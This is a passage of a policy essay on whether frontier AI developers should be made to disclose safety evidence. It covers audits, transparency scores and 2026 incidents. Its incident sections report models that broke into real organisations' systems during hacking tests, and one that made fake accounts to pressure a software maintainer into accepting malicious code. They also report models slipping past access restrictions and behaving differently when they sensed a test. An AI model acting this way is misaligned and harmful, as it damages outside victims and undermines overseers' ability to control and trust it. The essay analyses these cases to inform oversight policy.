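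If every developer must report, a frank one stands out less. This partly answers the argument that companies are more candid when reporting is voluntary, but a company may still fear that victims will use its report in court. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine some reports, and letting a company still dealing with an incident send a short notice first and a full account later.

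They accept that a disclosure law can discourage testing, and would therefore set minimum requirements for risk assessments as well.

### The claim that disclosure changes nothing

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, are among the best-known critics of disclosure laws. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) examines rules meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions, such as taking out a loan, choosing a cancer treatment or talking to the police after an arrest. They argue that most people do not read the information or cannot use it. They go further in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), writing that disclosure "does not work; it cannot be fixed". For example, a federal agency designed a clearer mortgage form that did well in experiments, but borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they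 complete a mortgage and can easily overlook the improved one.

This evidence is mostly about consumers, whereas the main readers of AI safety reports are likely to be officials, researchers and journalists. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that expert readers need a disclosure law, because consumer watchdogs can get information without one and often test products themselves. Watchdogs can do this for products that anyone can buy, but outsiders cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally, or reconstruct its record of near misses.

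In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, Eric Orts of the Wharton School replies that the two professors ignore many disclosure rules that seem to work. He argues that companies' financial reports probably reduce fraud, and that the information large financial institutions must give the Federal Reserve could help it prevent a crisis. He does not measure these effects.

Fung and colleagues began as sceptics and found that some disclosure policies were costly failures while others clearly worked. The successful ones gave people facts when and where they were already making a decision, and companies noticed when those decisions changed. In Los Angeles, restaurants must display a hygiene grade in the window. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that diners took the grades into account and restaurants became cleaner. According to Weil and colleagues, some chemical companies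 that had to disclose their toxic pollution cut it even before the public or the press responded.

Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions that Fung and colleagues set for disclosure to succeed. Developers know things that others need to know, and they can make their models safer. But experts do not agree on how to measure the danger, and disclosure is a poor tool when society cannot accept uneven results. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of requiring stations to label it, because labels would have left some communities breathing more lead than others. Similarly, if nine AI developers respond to disclosure by strengthening their safeguards and a tenth does not, the tenth's model could still help someone start an epidemic.

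Disclosure cannot be the whole policy for the worst risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the state's approach was to start with disclosure and build up evidence for later regulation. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that lawmakers who have passed a disclosure rule may consider the job done. Tobacco regulation gives some support to this fear, because cigarette companies lobbied for a one-line health warning in place of a stronger one. At least one AI developer has asked governments to go further than disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* endorses the state disclosure laws but calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient".

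### Evidence that would weaken the case

The case for a legal duty to disclose would be much weaker if developers regularly volunteered bad news, even when facing competition. It would also be weaker if a stock market listing already made companies disclose dangers to the public, though that would not cover developers that stay private.

The new state laws should also make companies disclose information they had not already published. If developers only relabel their old system cards, the laws may still prevent them from cutting back later, but outsiders will learn little. An authority must also have a realistic chance of catching a company that hides a result. Otherwise, even a large fine would not outweigh what the company gains by hiding it.

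Finally, the reports have to reach someone who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the information stays inside a state agency with little authority, society will bear the burden of reporting and get few of its benefits. They would share it with governors, legislatures and the federal government, which has more expertise in national security, and also with the public where that is safe.

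## The case that reports need outside checking

Unravelling works only if a firm cannot lie, but AI developers mostly design, run and mark their own tests. A system card could look much the same whether the developer describes its safeguards accurately, exaggerates them or misjudges them. Supporters of outside checking therefore care less about whether a law requires a report than about whether someone independent can test its contents.

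Checking could also remove some of the doubt about why a developer has reported nothing. In the earlier example of 100 models, outsiders could not tell the 10 that had failed a test from the 50 that nobody had tested. If an auditor confirmed which models the developers had tested, outsiders would know that the 10 were dangerous and that each of the 50 had a 20% chance of being dangerous. Developers might respond by testing less, as they might under a duty to disclose. But an auditor with access to a model, unlike a reader of reports, can run the test anyway.

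### Who would do the checking

California has made government partly responsible for checking companies' safety claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a group led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies have powers to verify what the companies claim. Officials can keep secrets and don't depend on a developer for fees. But these powers are of little use without people who can use them, and the Carnegie group writes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so the state seems less prepared to verify companies' claims than to trust them.

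Private auditors could do more of the checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, and judge the developers' practices against relevant standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, because even an unreleased model can do harm. They would publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Under the White House accord, auditors report only to the board.

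Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more access, so they rely less on the company's word, and the paper recommends that the leading developers adopt it soon. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. So an audit in 2026 can catch mistakes and overstatement, but a company determined to fool its auditors might succeed. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would benefit from demand for audits, but admitting that audits can't yet rule out deception does not help their case.

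Another approach is to put evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with METR, a nonprofit evaluation group. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, so it would let evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR employees started working inside the company, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can still require them to redact some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees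 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Under these arrangements, a company could obey every disclosure law, open its files to auditors and still release a model that its own safety staff thought dangerous. Some people therefore want developers to need a government body's approval before releasing the most capable models, as some bills before Congress would require. They argue that a developer that delays a doubtful model on its own loses ground to its rivals, and that a rule binding every developer would remove this disadvantage.

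But an approval rule needs a standard, and nobody has a good one yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model may have learned to do well on existing tests. Supporters of approval reply that a strict requirement would push companies to develop better methods. It might, but in the meantime officials would have to approve or reject models on weak evidence. Approval before public release would also come too late for a model the developer was already using internally.

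### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work at Anthropic is the best-documented example of outside checking at a frontier developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Part of the argument was that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic had not noticed was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment existed.

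Anthropic gave METR the internal version of the report, which included material left out of the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They worked only from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, so they did not have an employee's access, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter its conclusions.

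The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk if there were one.

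A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. If the models are safe because they are not yet capable of causing a catastrophe, the conclusion could stop being true with the next model or the one after. It might hold for longer if reliable safeguards were what made the models safe.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public report would therefore have trusted one of the main safeguards too much.

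Anthropic may not have been trying to look good. A company has an honest security reason to remove accounts of how its monitoring failed, while accounts of the monitoring working are safer to publish. A developer that redacts only for security can therefore make its public report too favourable, and only someone who has also read the unredacted version can tell by how much.

### Public conclusions and private evidence

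METR found a similar gap in another part of the August report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was.

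METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR published a longer investigation of the speed-up on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, holding around fifteen interviews and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

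METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had not kept that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. They still cannot judge whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence well, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

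Redaction doesn't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions. Reviewers who have both can judge whether the redactions would mislead a reader.

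Outside reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since.

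Sometimes preparing for an outside check is enough to reveal a problem. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its first disclosure had been incomplete even though it was apparently trying to be thorough.

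Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is not enough to check companies' claims about risk, because they are often too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. She accepts that companies will need some redactions, but the November investigation shows how easily redactions can prevent this scrutiny. If an evaluator publishes its verdict without the evidence, readers have to trust it as they would have had to trust the company, although the evaluator has less reason to abuse that trust.

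### Auditors who depend on the company they audit

The main objection to private auditing is that an auditor may be lenient with a company that chooses and pays it. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. A damaging report would end the contract and cost the auditor $5 million. Suppose also that an overseer rechecks one audit in twenty and withdraws the licence, worth $40 million, of any auditor it catches softening its findings. Softening the findings would then cost the auditor $2 million on average, less than the $5 million it would lose by reporting them in full. The overseer would have to recheck more than one audit in eight to make softening unprofitable. If someone else chose and paid the auditor, a damaging report would cost it nothing, and even rare rechecks could keep it honest.

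Economists tested a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

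Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers to satisfy the regulator.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. Factories audited under the new system cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

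This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers randomly chose which factories faced the new rules. It shows that the terms on which auditors work can determine whether an audit is useful. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI risk. An engineer can put a second instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users, and they have no such limit to compare their findings with.

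METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn investigation, only free use of the company's models, which it needed mostly to analyse data. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be financially independent of the company they assess and to own no shares in it.

An evaluator can also depend on a company in ways that don't involve money. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. SE Gyges also objects that the comparison with bank supervisors fails, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, while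 a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

METR's autumn reviews, published after the essay appeared in September, are some evidence against it. METR called Anthropic's case inadequate, suggested that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold, and told readers how much evidence was missing. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would be unlikely to have written this. But the essay's point about authority still holds, because an evaluator that needs continued access has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel, and outsiders would find it hard to detect a criticism it chose not to make.

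### The supply of independent auditors

Gujarat's design needs a pool of qualified, interchangeable auditors, which AI doesn't have yet. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, run the four-company pilot and investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that assigned auditors to developers at random in 2026 would often end up assigning METR. The six people METR placed at Anthropic are also a small team for such a large company.

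Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. New evaluators will help only if they are good at the work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outside testers can also cause harm. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The UK AI Security Institute also had a serious incident in July 2026.

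Independent auditors are scarce partly because the people who understand frontier AI tend to know one another and change jobs. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves are not improper, and the state office presumably needs the expertise. A rule that excluded everyone with past or likely future ties to a developer would leave few people to do the audits.

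Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They would also standardize contracts to make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are paid and rechecking their work deserve priority. A central fund that developers had to finance but could not direct would be feasible even with few auditors, and one evaluator could repeat part of another's work.

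### What checking needs from companies and the law

Supporters of outside checking can accept much of the case for voluntary reporting. They can let companies choose many of their own tests and keep dangerous or valuable details confidential, as long as an evaluator sees those details. Brundage and colleagues also favour legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, which resembles the safe harbours that supporters of candid reporting want. METR gained access to Anthropic through voluntary agreements, well before any American law would have required it.

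But a developer can refuse to make such an agreement, or end one it has made. Supporters of outside checking therefore need to adopt parts of the case for mandatory disclosure. They need a legal right of access that the company cannot withdraw, penalties for deceiving the auditor, and rules that make companies state their safety claims precisely. Even with complete access, an auditor cannot test aDeveloper's promise that its monitoring is "robust", but could test a claim that the monitoring catches 95% of attempts to disable it by making 200 attempts and counting how many are caught.

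## Do developers report bad news without being made to?

Voluntary reporting can replace a legal duty only if developers publish results that make them look bad. Since 2023, researchers have scored what AI companies disclose. In the summer of 2026, several developers faced a harder test of candour because their own models had broken into other organizations' computers.

### Scores for openness

The most detailed measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers companies that develop large, general models on which people build other products. Bommasani and colleagues cited its 2024 edition in their report for California. A company earns a point for each of 100 indicators on which it publishes enough, such as whether it names its five main sources of licensed data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average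 score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers settled the 2025 scores before October of that year, so no American state law on frontier AI had yet taken effect.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models and how that use affects society. They disclosed more about safety evaluations, but often too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it later gave the model. Overlap can inflate a score, so it is the kind of unflattering fact one would expect a seller to leave out.

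The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. It also scored a different set of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were scored for the first time and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training in 2024, but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to send the researchers reports on their own practices fell from 74% to 30%. Stricter indicators also can't easily explain why Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost only 6 and Anthropic 5. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, raised their scores significantly.

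IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate the data. xAI, which told a court that such disclosure would destroy the value of its data, scored 14. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it has less to lose from disclosure.

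The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which somewhat supports the argument that customers reward openness. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, and it scored in the middle of the index, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If they are right, concern for reputation sets only a low minimum for disclosure, since the seven companies in the middle group averaged 36.

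The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or slightly lower. The panel graded what companies do as well as what they disclose, so a low grade may mean that a company takes few precautions or that it doesn't disclose the ones it takes.

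*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the promises they made from July 2023 onwards, using only evidence the companies had made public. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some of the 11 may have excellent security that they prefer not to describe, but outsiders can't distinguish them from any that broke the promise.

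OpenAI ranked first in this study but second to last in the transparency index among the six companies scored every year. A company's rank depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask, and neither measure includes a direct question about whether the company has published anything damaging.

### Late and missing system cards

The leading developers promised the White House that they would report publicly on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group that included xAI promised to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. In 2025, several of these companies released a model and published its safety document weeks later or not at all.

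| Product | Released in 2025 | Document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | System card on 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Short model card on 16 April |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April | No technical report |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Model card on 20 August |

The companies explained some of these cases. Google considered the March version of Gemini experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need its own card. Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers criticized Google over the delay because of its public commitments. xAI had also promised to finish its safety framework by May 2025 but did not publish one until the day the Grok 4 card came out.

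A late model card does not prove that the developer had a bad result to hide. The developer may have finished the model before the card and decided not to wait. But a customer who wanted to check Grok 4's safety tests before using it had to wait six weeks. The theory behind voluntary reporting depends on silence hurting the developer. It is unclear whether xAI lost any business because of the delay, but the harm to it seems to have been fairly small.

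### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that two of its own models, one of them unreleased, had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and the models had searched for the answers to the test.

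So Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the incident before OpenAI did. OpenAI said its own security staff had noticed the unusual activity, but in July it did not say when, so readers could not tell whether it had known before Hugging Face went public. In OpenAI's favour, it came forward when Hugging Face had not identified the attacker and might have needed a long time to do so. It also called the incident "unprecedented" rather than trying to make it sound routine.

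OpenAI disclosed more over the next five weeks. On 28 July, it added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that the models had got into a few more accounts during other tests. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack with the seven bullet points OpenAI had published alongside it, and described heavy pressure on OpenAI to explain more. OpenAI released its full technical report on 26 August, and Washenko (2026) covered it the same day in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

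In that report, OpenAI described two earlier episodes it had left out of the July statement. In May, models in its test environment had communicated with one another in ways staff did not expect. In early July, models had caused an outage of an internal system. OpenAI also attributed most of the attack to the unreleased model, whereas in July it had named both models without saying which had done more.

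Arnold and Llerena asked in July whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents that should have warned it. The public did not learn until late August that there had been at least two related episodes. OpenAI may not have understood either of them at the time, and it may still have been working out what had happened when it made its first statement. But if employees had warned about security months earlier, as *The New York Times* reported, the company had reason to look closely at both.

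OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face within five days of the victim's announcement. It took about three months to tell the public about the May episode, which is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company, and by then an outside victim had drawn attention to its tests. One company's behaviour over one summer is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that outside victims prompt disclosure.

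OpenAI accepted outside scrutiny of the attack. It asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done, and asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to assess the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood were to publish their findings and the terms of their work. OpenAI would probably not have agreed to this if it had planned to keep hiding the worst of what happened.

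### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July, staff began reviewing transcripts (logs of what a model did and wrote) from 141,006 test runs. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. They notified the organizations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. In the most serious case, a model accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data.

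*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations and that neither had noticed anything. This makes Anthropic's disclosure better evidence of candour than OpenAI's. Anthropic could have apologized privately to each organization and told nobody else. Any of the three might have gone to the press, but companies often settle such matters quietly.

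Even an honest developer can't disclose incidents it hasn't looked for, and Anthropic took much longer to find the incidents than to report them. The earliest of the three dated from April, and the fourth, which the first search missed, dated from January. The company had the transcripts all along, and it admitted that neither it nor its testing partner had reviewed them thoroughly enough.

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was also too favorable to its models. It mostly blamed the configuration error that had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so it thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. It considered what happened closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

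In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. A closer study suggested that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were not. The company was most worried about Mythos 5. When researchers restarted it from points in the transcript with stronger hints that its targets were real, it generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully in about 30% of cases. Anthropic said that its earlier system cards had described only milder forms of this behaviour and that its pre-release tests had given no warning of anything so severe.

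Anthropic replaced a flattering account of its product with a damaging one and published the transcript so that others could check, which few companies would do. This is among the best evidence that a frontier developer will volunteer bad news. By then, however, Anthropic had agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. That investigation might have contradicted the flattering account, so the prospect of outside checking may partly explain the disclosure. This possibility should be taken seriously because the Indian auditors reported more honestly once engineers began to recheck their readings.

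The July account was partly wrong because Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, as the company acknowledged. Waiting for a complete analysis would have left the public uninformed until September. Publishing quickly to meet a legal deadline would carry the same risk of error.

### Meta's short statement

Meta came third, revealing on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another organization during testing (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). In a CNN story that ABC7 San Francisco ran as *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), a spokesperson "confirmed" the incident. Journalists often use that word when a company is responding to a story they already have, so Meta may not have volunteered the news.

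Meta told Reuters that its model had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The comparison made the incident sound familiar, and Meta could make it only because two competitors had already reported similar incidents.

In Dye's model, a firm can withhold bad news more safely when outsiders are unsure whether it has any. This helps explain why three developers disclosed, in about two weeks, that their hacking tests had spilled onto the real internet. After 21 July, reporters and officials knew this could happen and could ask every developer whether it had, so silence became more suspicious. Disclosure also became easier, because the third company to admit an incident attracts less attention than the first. Neither incentive existed before Hugging Face and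 OpenAI had spoken, so neither can be relied on to produce the first disclosure.

### The British government's test

The public learned about another incident from a government tester. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models hacking exercises to find out whether criminals could misuse the models. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, disclosed that AI agents had acted without permission against real people and organizations.

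Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the UK AISI reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found 19 unauthorized actions against outsiders, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

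AISI acknowledged that it had helped make the behaviour possible by deliberately giving the models internet access and turning off safeguards. It published all this a week after discovering the problem. The institute has no product to sell and no investors to worry about, although a public body can be as reluctant as a company to admit a mistake.

Anthropic's first response was a bland statement that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The company also promised to investigate.

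AISI and Anthropic both published detailed studies of the case in October. AISI (2026) replayed the scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real situations. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, and called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a message from the model to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

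The October assessment was far franker than the August statement. But the institute had run the tests and was publishing its own analysis, so a milder account from Anthropic would have looked evasive. The case is therefore better evidence for outside testing than for voluntary reporting. Outside testing also depends heavily on goodwill, because a developer that dislikes the publicity can stop giving the institute early access to its models.

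### Disclosure without a public scandal

Two weeks earlier, on 9 October, Anthropic had published a report on incidents from its own tests and internal use of Claude. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it got round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access code. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

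This comes closer to what supporters of voluntary reporting hope for. The incidents were small and embarrassing, and Anthropic seems to have found them itself. It published them under a new practice of reporting on its models' behaviour between system cards and risk reports. In September it had promised clear criteria for what it would include and when.

Outsiders can't judge whether the impact really was minimal, though, because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and gave less detail than usual. It did so for sensible reasons, partly because the organizations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic had also briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, so it could hardly have counted on secrecy.

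All of these disclosures came after 16 July. Until then, the public did not know that one of Anthropic's models had broken into a real system in January, that others had done so from April onwards, or that OpenAI's models had behaved unexpectedly in May. After Hugging Face spoke, developers searched their records, called in outside reviewers and, in Anthropic's case, kept publishing for months. What is known about the first half of 2026 gives little reason to think they would have done the same without an outside victim, even at a slower pace, though it is possible.

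Companies also differ greatly in how much they disclose. Anthropic published a series of reports, including one that corrected its own mistake, and OpenAI followed a short first statement with a long technical report. Meta gave only a few sentences to the press. Under a rule that relied on voluntary candour, these three companies would disclose very different amounts of information about the same sort of event.

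### Why nobody can count the unreported incidents

Outsiders cannot properly measure developers' candour because they see only the incidents developers publish, not how many they found. If developers have published ten incidents, they may have found about 11, if they publish 90% of what they find, or 100, if they publish 10%. Published incidents look like evidence of openness, while outsiders never see the hidden ones that would count against it, so the public record tends to make voluntary reporting look better than it is.

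The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic knew of no such break-ins until it searched, and its first search missed one. AISI had scanned around 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A developer that has never searched can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents.

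Statisticians can sometimes estimate a total, including cases nobody has seen, by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose biologists catch and tag 100 fish in a lake, return them to the water, and later catch another 100, of which 20 have tags. The first catch was apparently about a fifth of the fish, so the lake holds roughly 500. With AI incidents, one list could come from developers and the other from victims.

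The lists overlap too little to try this. Hugging Face and OpenAI both say they detected the July attack, but the two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. Even with more cases, the lists would not be independent. Both are likely to include large, noisy attacks and omit quiet ones, so the estimate would miss the incidents that are easiest to hide.

An auditor could instead search a developer's transcripts and compare the findings with what the developer had published. A small random sample would probably miss rare incidents. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six of 141,006 runs, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. The auditor would need to search every transcript and confirm that the developer had handed over the full set. Such a search is feasible, since Anthropic's staff found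 the first three incidents in about a day using an AI search tool, although the set they searched was incomplete.

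## Does a stock market listing force safety disclosure?

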